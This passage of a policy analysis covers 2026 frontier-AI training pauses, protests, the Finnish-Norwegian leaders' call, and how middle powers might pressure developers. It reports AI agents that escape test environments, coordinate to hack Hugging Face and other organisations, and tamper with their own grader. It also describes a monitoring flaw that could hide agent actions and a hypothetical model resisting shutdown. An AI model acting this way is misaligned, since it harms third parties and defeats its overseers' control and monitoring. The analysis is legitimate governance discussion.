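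Anthropic's example probably still helped. Governments could ask every company for a safety framework because a few had shown that it could be done, much as the existing draft helped campaigners in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza. But some of the largest companies produced frameworks only after governments requested them with a deadline, and Mistral and Zhipu did not produce them even then.

Competition probably does more to improve the kinds of safety that customers notice. A business that buys a coding assistant will complain if the assistant deletes files or lies about its work, and may switch to a competitor that has fixed the problem. But the business can't easily tell whether the developer tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, or how well the developer protects the model weights.

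## The 2026 pauses: employees, protesters and the public

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended or postponed work on their most capable models. No regulator had ordered them to, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause only months earlier. Protesters and AI company employees were calling for a slowdown at the time, but their pressure may not have caused the pauses. Both the protests and the pauses followed a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked other organisations, and some of the pauses came before the largest protests.

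### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House accord

In July OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws, with the model's usual safeguards deliberately switched off. According to Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), the AI agents escaped from their test environment, coordinated through a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

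Other developers soon reported attacks by their own models, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. On 5 August it emerged that Meta's Muse model had hacked a company during a security test. The Gemini break-ins dated from May, but Google disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

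OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful actions. OpenAI said it needed the time to test the security of its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links these decisions to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework.

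Employees of AI companies had meanwhile asked governments, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to control the speed of frontier development. Fist and Khan assessed the letter's claims and summarise their findings in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automating AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up growth in AI capabilities.

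The warning that reached the widest public came from Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote on 8 September that both companies were "gambling with our lives". WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Democratic and Republican lawmakers responded. Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American developers to agree on the pace of development.

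Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every developer admit "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and companies to control the pace of AI together, and he wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same and would delay selling shares to the public until 2027, citing safety.

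In January, Amodei had called a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on anyway. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: companies were increasingly using AI to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Puel calls Anthropic's commitment the first that a laboratory had made without waiting for others, but Anthropic had already promised in 2023 to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

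OpenAI paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, so the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably a misprint for the 20th. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet.

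On 28 September OpenAI halted the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It came after OpenAI's pauses, so it cannot have caused them.

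### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large amount of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

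Anthropic is using the time to make its models harder to steal and their behaviour more reliable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, beyond the dozens it had already moved, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. He puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, so the delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. But smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

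Anthropic also took a partial measure, postponing the general release of some advanced models and restricting its own use of one. The company had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

Another measure is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. A fixed wait has more effect as research gets faster. If each model needed 90 days to develop the next one, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of new generations in a year from about four to three and a half. If AI shortened the work to 10 days, the same wait would reduce the number from about 36 to 15,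 and a 60-day wait would reduce it to five. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait.

Amodei recommends that the law start by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic, his own company, has adopted less than a quarter of that. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to investors who want new models quickly. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

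By early December, OpenAI had resumed the training it had paused, while Anthropic's delay continued.

| What stopped | Company's explanation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release (August) | Needed stronger security and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run (August) | Needed more evidence of the model's behaviour | Restarted on 28 August |
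| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models (September) | A research model had reached the internet | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | No known release |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model (November) | Wanted to meet a higher safety and security standard | On hold until at least January |
| Anthropic: general release of some advanced models (autumn) | The models did not meet its standards | On hold |

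### The protests

PauseAI, which organised the British parliamentarians' letter to Google, has groups in 17 countries. The Guardian reported in October, in an article reprinted by the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva, that the group's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week.

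Turnout at street protests has grown less clearly. In February, PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports a peak crowd of about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* also reports hundreds of people at another London march in late November, after months of alarming news.

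Pull the Plug has about 300 members and wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. Its organisers say an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry supports it. Its members interrupt industry events. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, thinks direct action turns the public against the cause.

In the United States, an organisation called Irreplaceable coordinated walkouts across 50 cities and college campuses on 20 October. Climate activists and leaders of unions and civil rights groups had founded it in August. Individual events could be small. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's offices. In Boston, students called for a freeze on AI development alongside the head of a teachers' union, who wanted schools to rely less on screens (Boston 25 News, 2026).

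More than 100 groups from 15 European countries took part in a campaign against data centres on 6 and 7 November, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo. They want governments to stop approving large data centres until there are rules for assessing the environmental and social effects. They object to the centres' electricity and water use, noise and pollution. A moratorium might slow AI by limiting computing capacity in Europe, but developers could build elsewhere, and they could address all these complaints without testing their models more carefully.

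These campaigns have attracted people with very different worries, which helps recruitment but makes it harder to agree on a demand that a company could meet. The campaigners in Bangladesh, by contrast, could give the brands a contract to sign. WeMove Europe's August petition to the EU's institutions and member states, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), is more specific, asking them to make companies prove to independent evaluators that their most powerful systems are safe, and to lead international efforts towards a temporary pause. It is also one of the few campaigns that plainly seek to use foreign governments against American developers.

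### What caused the pauses

The Hugging Face attack is the best explanation for OpenAI's August pause. The company cited the attack, and both the work it stopped and the repairs it made involved the kind of environment the agents had escaped from. OpenAI said in September that the pause had not halted all research, which is consistent with an effort to fix a particular weakness. At the time of the pause, PauseAI was gaining only about 100 volunteers a week, and the protests in three capitals, the American walkouts and the data-centre campaign had not yet happened. The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information after OpenAI had announced the pause. Fear of lawsuits may also have contributed, since a company that continued unchanged after such an attack would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

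An incident also came just before the September pause, but public attention may have affected OpenAI's response. WYSO reports that independent researchers found earlier escapes which, they say, OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. If they are right, OpenAI had carried on after some earlier escapes, yet in September it stopped its most advanced training after a model gained limited internet access. By then Coxon had resigned, Amodei had published his essay and reporters were following every incident. OpenAI had also learned in July how much damage escaped agents could do, which might have been reason enough to pause. The PauseAI protests in European capitals came before this pause, while the American walkouts came almost three weeks after OpenAI had resumed.

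Staff played a more visible part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about the model. But the decision also suited OpenAI's commercial interests, because businesses are unlikely to want an agent that takes unauthorised actions.

Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain, because Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. Anthropic had sold $81 billion of shares in its stock-market debut on 19 November, the largest such sale ever. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day and then fell to around $1.3 trillion. Amodei acknowledges that holding back models has been costly, so a wish to please investors does not explain the delay. That wish might explain why the public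 heard of the delay only after the sale, though it is unclear when Anthropic made the decision. OpenAI, by contrast, had postponed its own share sale.

The prospect of legislation is a better explanation. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress at the start of the month, and Amodei used the essay to propose a federal law. He said Anthropic's voluntary measures showed that it believed in the proposals. A company that has already done what it recommends is more likely to persuade legislators and to influence the details of the law.

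The timing is also consistent with foreign pressure. The Commission received replies to its November questions six days before Amodei's announcement, so Anthropic had a reason to show that it had changed its safety practices. But the possible fines may be too small to justify delaying a model, and Amodei's proposals concern American law. The Commission's questions may have contributed to the delay, but nothing suggests that they were decisive.

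Employees probably had more influence than protesters, because developers compete to hire them and they know what happens inside the company. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, doubts part of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because applicants may name the practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Amodei also has a stake in this story, and his account does not establish that any company paused because it feared losing staff.

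The incidents probably caused much of the protest as well as the pauses, so sign-ups and pauses would rise together even if the protests had no influence on executives. The February march is a rough test of that influence. Hundreds of people marched past the developers' London offices, but OpenAI's first publicised pause came only after its agents had attacked another company.

### Whether the companies gain from restraint

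Critics suspect that Amodei wants rules that would protect Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Il Foglio describes the plan as a classic way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on everyone else.

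The cost could be much harder for smaller companies to bear. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. The same arrangement would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in California's law, 40% of that revenue, although a smaller company should need fewer evaluators. The article also raises concerns about open-source developers, whose cheaper models compete with Anthropic's. It questions the independence of METR, which gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

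Amodei's proposals do not all favour Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they have complied with AI laws. A company that wanted only to burden its competitors would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

Even if its motive is selfish, a company that has accepted a costly rule may help outsiders impose it on its rivals, as Citigroup offered to do. The objection is stronger as an argument about who should design the rule. If Anthropic chose the threshold or the auditors, it could exempt its own weaknesses and penalize those of its competitors. A legislature could set the threshold high enough to spare small developers, and an independent body could appoint and pay the auditors.

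Il Foglio also complains that Amodei did not explain his forecast that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. The criticism is fair, but it does less to weaken the case for outside evaluators, because the attacks that had already happened are reason enough to want them.

### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. An agreement to delay new models could count as such a limit, even if its purpose were safety, because customers would wait longer for better products. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei used his September essay to ask for a waiver so that frontier developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

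Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that meet to discuss release dates could also discuss prices or how to keep out a new competitor. Even with an American exemption, the companies would still be exposed to competition authorities abroad.

Rivals could coordinate with less contact. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, earlier proposed that evaluations of dangerous capabilities determine when developers pause. If a government or independent auditor ran those evaluations, the companies would have less need to exchange commercial plans. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid the problem altogether, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement.

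### Who decides when a pause ends

OpenAI decided for itself that it was safe to resume on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October. By contrast, a shipowner whose ship is banned from European ports cannot end the ban by declaring it seaworthy. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, published the results of a trial review they had done earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

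Short pauses can do some good. OpenAI used its 11 days to find and repair flaws, and Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. But it will make that judgement while investors are waiting for the next model. Embedded evaluators could warn the public if the work was unfinished, provided the companies let them see enough. Mowshowitz writes that the developers have not granted the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

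Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are insufficient and says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Under his proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

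An American law might not be enough either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei thinks careful development can reduce the risks sooner. If Lifland is right about the timeline, even a strict American law would only give the United States more time to reach an agreement with other countries.

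## The September 2026 leaders' call: pressure from countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer of their own to slow down. If a dangerous model harms their citizens, someone in California or Beijing will probably have made the decisions that led to the harm. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement asking for more control over those decisions. They released it during the United Nations (UN) General Assembly in New York, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and nine days after Amodei's first essay.

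### What the leaders asked for

The leaders make three demands in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). First, companies should write transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Second, governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted testing. Third, UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

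The leaders demand mandatory tests, but a test is mandatory only if someone can punish a company for skipping it. They address this demand to the companies and name no enforcer. They also set no thresholds. The call is not binding (Hindustan Times, 2026), and governments would still have to negotiate any agency or global testing regime.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. The five officially recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency built the same way would have strong inspection rights in Norway and Finland but depend on voluntary cooperation in the United States and China, where inspections matter most.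 The IAEA's origins are a more encouraging precedent, because Washington and Moscow supported it to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and Washington and Beijing may both want to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else.

At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included two Finnish leaders and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Eight of the countries belong to the European Union (EU), including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The rest include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined or Stanciuc had counted Finland twice,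 once for each signature. Other leaders can still sign.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Russia and India had not signed at launch. The first five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and any one of them could veto a resolution making the leaders' standards binding. The absent countries also host nearly all the frontier developers.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. This argument from cross-border harm does not depend on a race to the bottom.

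The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks the leaders chose the wrong remedy. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, he says, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and computer hacking laws. He expects the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, to quickly end the recklessness. He is right that existing law is faster, but Kenya and Singapore cannot make an American prosecutor use it. Hacking laws also apply mainly after an attack, whereas the leaders want models tested beforehand.

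It is hard to find anything a developer did because of the call. The Straits Times lists three recent steps by companies: Microsoft published a draft code of conduct on 14 September, Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture on 18 September, and OpenAI published its safety proposals on 21 September, the day of the launch. Some developers had therefore already offered independent evaluation when the leaders asked for it. The call could still matter if it helps turn those offers into duties, or extends them to companies that have offered nothing.

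### Red lines, and the declarations that followed

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025 with the support of Nobel laureates and AI researchers, had asked governments for much more. It urged them to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. It warned that people would find it increasingly difficult to meaningfully control AI in the coming years.

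A red line is a prohibition, whereas the thresholds in the leaders' call would only trigger a meeting. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can copy itself onto other companies' computers and resist being shut down. If governments had agreed on a red line against this, the developer would have to stop. Under the leaders' proposal, governments would meet to discuss the model, and the developer could keep using it unless they agreed on further action.

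The leaders may have had good reasons to ask for less. A prohibition needs a definition that a tester can apply, and governments that disagree about what to prohibit may still agree to share test results. But the campaign's deadline is about to pass without an agreement, and in late November 2026 the UN secretary-general was still asking governments to begin talks.

France had not joined the September call, but on 9 November it issued its own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries, including France, and ten companies signed at first. The other five countries, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, had all signed the September call. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. China and the United States did not sign either, although the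 American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. This could make companies' results easier to compare than under the Seoul commitments. The companies also promise mechanisms for shutting models down. But the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA, which helped to organise the red-lines campaign, complained that it lacks teeth.

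No official EU representative took part, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Unlike Norway and Bahrain, the EU has a law that could make passing an evaluation a condition of selling frontier models.

Macron moved closer to that idea two weeks later. In a video message to an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. His proposal would put commercial pressure behind a voluntary declaration, but the principles would have to become precise enough for a customs officer or a court to identify violations.

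At the same summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned against a race to the bottom on AI safety standards, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports. He asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to that timetable.

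### Landmines: a treaty without the largest armies

Smaller countries have made rules without the great powers before. In the mid-1990s, governments discussed antipersonnel landmines within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any member could block a ban. In October 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention and return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a treaty. In December 1997, 122 governments signed it.

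The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, yet the treaty changed some of their behaviour. The legal trade in antipersonnel mines almost ended, because most potential buyers had promised not to acquire them. In 2014 the United States said it would follow the treaty's main requirements everywhere except the Korean peninsula. The United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992, so the treaty only partly explains these changes.

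That restraint was easy to reverse because it depended on each president. Donald Trump dropped the policy in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since its full-scale invasion. Outsiders had made mines disreputable, but governments still used or supplied them when they thought a war required it.

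The landmine treaty did most of its good through its own members, who destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines and cleared a great deal of land. The signatories of the 2026 call have nothing comparable to give up. If Norway promised never to train a dangerous frontier model, the world would be no safer, because no one in Norway was planning to train one. The call therefore depends much more than the treaty did on changing the behaviour of non-signatories.

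In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced their withdrawal from the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed the AI call the following year, and Stubb was already Finland's president when it left the treaty. The leaders of these three countries know from experience how hard it is to keep a rule that a dangerous neighbour ignores. American officials use the same argument about China when they reject limits on AI.

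### Autonomous weapons: large votes and no treaty

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human control, have instead tried to get the military powers to join them. Governments began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the same convention that had failed to ban landmines.

The campaigners have persuaded most countries. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but such resolutions are not binding. In September, nearly 130 countries had also agreed on a text defining the weapons, which AFP, in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Defining them had taken more than a decade.

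The convention's members then met in Geneva for a week in November to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. After arguing overnight over a few words, the delegates agreed on 21 November to keep talking and develop new rules within two years, without deciding whether those rules would be binding.

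The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement for disarmament. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's description seems fairer, because the meeting kept the major military powers in the negotiations but also gave them two more years to develop and deploy the weapons.

The convention can adopt a measure only if all 128 members agree, so any one government can block it. Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention, as the landmine campaigners did. They could probably write a strict treaty quickly, but the countries that make most of the weapons would be free to ignore it.

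The leaders behind the AI call face the same choice, because they want UN members to explore the new institution together. If they insist on including the United States and China, either country can weaken the standards. If they proceed without those two, they need some way to penalize companies in countries that have not joined. Because frontier developers sell their products around the world, foreign governments have an opportunity to pressure them that does not exist with a national army.

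### Whether a joint market could make a developer comply

LaForge and Orr propose that middle powers jointly close their markets to developers that refuse outside testing. The compliance condition shows how large and believable that threat would have to be. The figures below are invented.

A developer has revenue of $60 billion a year, a quarter of which ($15 billion) comes from the coalition's countries. Half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, so a year's exclusion would cost it $7.5 billion. Complying would cost it $1.7 billion, made up of $0.2 billion for audits and tests and $1.5 billion in profit lost to rivals because of the delay.

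If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the coalition will exclude it for refusing, it expects to lose 0.3 × 7.5 = $2.25 billion, and it complies. If it puts the chance at 20%, it expects to lose only $1.5 billion, and it refuses. The break-even chance is 1.7 ÷ 7.5, or about 23%.

| Change to the example | Profit at stake | Cost of complying | Chance of exclusion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
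| None | $7.5 billion | $1.7 billion | 23% |
| Members with half the coalition's market leave | $3.75 billion | $1.7 billion | 45% |
| Exclusion would last two years | $15 billion | $1.7 billion | 11% |
| Rivals face the same tests, so delay costs only $0.3 billion | $7.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| A country with a twentieth of the coalition's market acts alone | $0.375 billion | $1.7 billion | More than 100% |

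In this example, a small country acting alone cannot win even if everyone is certain it will carry out its threat. It needs the coalition, which must keep its larger members. If countries with a quarter of the joint market left the coalition, a 30% chance of exclusion would mean an expected loss of just under $1.7 billion for the developer, and it would refuse.

The coalition gains most by also applying the rule to the developer's rivals, which cuts the required chance of exclusion to 7%. But this requires the coalition to treat Chinese and European developers as strictly as American ones.

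A developer has good reason to doubt the threat, because exclusion would also hurt the coalition. Hospitals, banks and software companies that had built their work around the model would have to replace it, and they would complain to their governments. If those governments expected to lose votes over this, the developer might put the chance of exclusion well below 23%.

Governments could begin by declining to buy from a developer themselves, a smaller penalty that is easier to carry out because it doesn't require passing a law. Suppose public bodies account for a tenth of the coalition's purchases. If the developer were certain to lose these contracts by refusing the tests, it would lose $0.75 billion of profit, which is too little on its own to make it comply. Adding a 20% chance of losing the other $6.75 billion raises the expected loss to $2.1 billion. That is enough to make the developer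 comply, although the same 20% chance was not enough before.

The coalition lacks most of the laws it would need. The EU can already restrict a model, though it has shown little sign of wanting to. The other signatories would have to pass their own laws, and the leaders' call does not oblige them to.

### Chip machines, data centres and shared tests

The Netherlands has more concentrated influence because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government attached safety conditions to sales of these machines, the conditions would eventually affect every frontier developer.

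Dutch export controls on ASML would be a clumsy way to enforce a testing rule. ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, which do not decide how OpenAI tests its models. Factories would also keep running the machines they already have, so a ban on new sales would take years to affect chip supply. Ending maintenance would work faster. The Dutch could not easily single out one careless developer, because careful developers use chips from the same factories.

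The machines also contain American technology. Washington has used this dependence to persuade the Dutch not to sell the best machines to China, and could use it again to resist Dutch conditions on American developers. Since Chinese chipmakers already cannot buy these machines, a cut in supply would hurt American developers most, which is what American opponents of safety rules fear. The Netherlands could overcome some of these problems by acting with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make other essential equipment and chips, but none of them was among the first signatories.

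Several signatories are good places to build data centres. Norway and Iceland have plenty of renewable electricity, and the United Arab Emirates has capital and land. In 2025, OpenAI announced projects in Norway and the Emirates. A host government could require a developer to report incidents at the site or admit inspectors.

The host gains bargaining power once the developer has built the data centre. Before construction, a company that dislikes Norway's conditions can go to Sweden, which was not among the first signatories either. As in the race between two jurisdictions, Norway would need its neighbours to adopt the same conditions. After construction, leaving would mean abandoning an expensive building, so the company would accept stricter terms. But a government that changes the terms after the company has spent its money may deter the next investor. The Emirates are in an even weaker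 position than Norway, because they need American permission to import the most advanced American chips.

Shared testing can make the other threats more effective, even though it imposes no penalty itself. A government that cannot examine a model has trouble showing that the developer broke a rule, so exclusion is harder to justify. Shared testing could also shorten delays, because a developer would need to pass only one set of tests if governments accepted each other's results. In the example above, halving the cost of delay to $0.75 billion would reduce the cost of complying to $0.95 billion and lower the chance of exclusion needed to make complying worthwhile from 23% to 13%.

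At Bridgetown, Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and more capacity to test AI in local conditions. He said a UN-supported network to build this capacity now has 27 centres in five regions. Countries with established testing institutes might help, although not all of them want a single system. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured closer exchanges on risk assessment but said states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

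Testers still need access to the model, which the developer can refuse or the American government can block, as the EU's cybersecurity agency has found. Joint testing is therefore most useful to a coalition that can also penalize a developer for withholding its model.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed to

The American government had rejected the idea of a central authority a year before Stubb and Støre proposed one. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This objection might not apply to an institution that only set standards and compared test results, but it almost certainly would apply to one that could verify what happens inside an American laboratory.

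Some of the governments that signed the leaders' call also joined the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States led. A government can consistently want both international oversight and good relations with Washington. But a government that values its place in an American-led group, and may also fear American tariffs, is less likely to shut out an American company. A developer would notice this when estimating the chance of exclusion.

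Senior officials from the United States and China met on 20 September, the day before the leaders' call, and promised further discussions on AI safety. The call is therefore unlikely to have brought them together. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping later that week, the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on continued talks. By the end of November they had not agreed on any limit on the development of AI.

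The channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers. The Chinese government might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick, credible explanation from the US government could prevent retaliation, especially if it included technical details that helped the company expel the agent. After the summer's incidents, neither government could treat this danger as remote.

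However, the channel does not change either country's reasons to race. A developer that skips its tests still gains the same advantage, and its government learns about a foreign accident only after it has happened. Limits would require each side to check what the other was training, and messages about incidents do not make that possible. Regular contact may make an agreement on limits easier to negotiate later. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, though they had been negotiating about tests for years.

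Middle powers such as Singapore or Switzerland might supply inspectors whom both rival governments could accept. Offering them a useful service may be easier for the coalition than trying to punish them. The coalition would first have to train enough inspectors and show that they could keep secrets, since each government would worry that inspectors might reveal its developers' models to the other side.

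### The meetings planned for 2027

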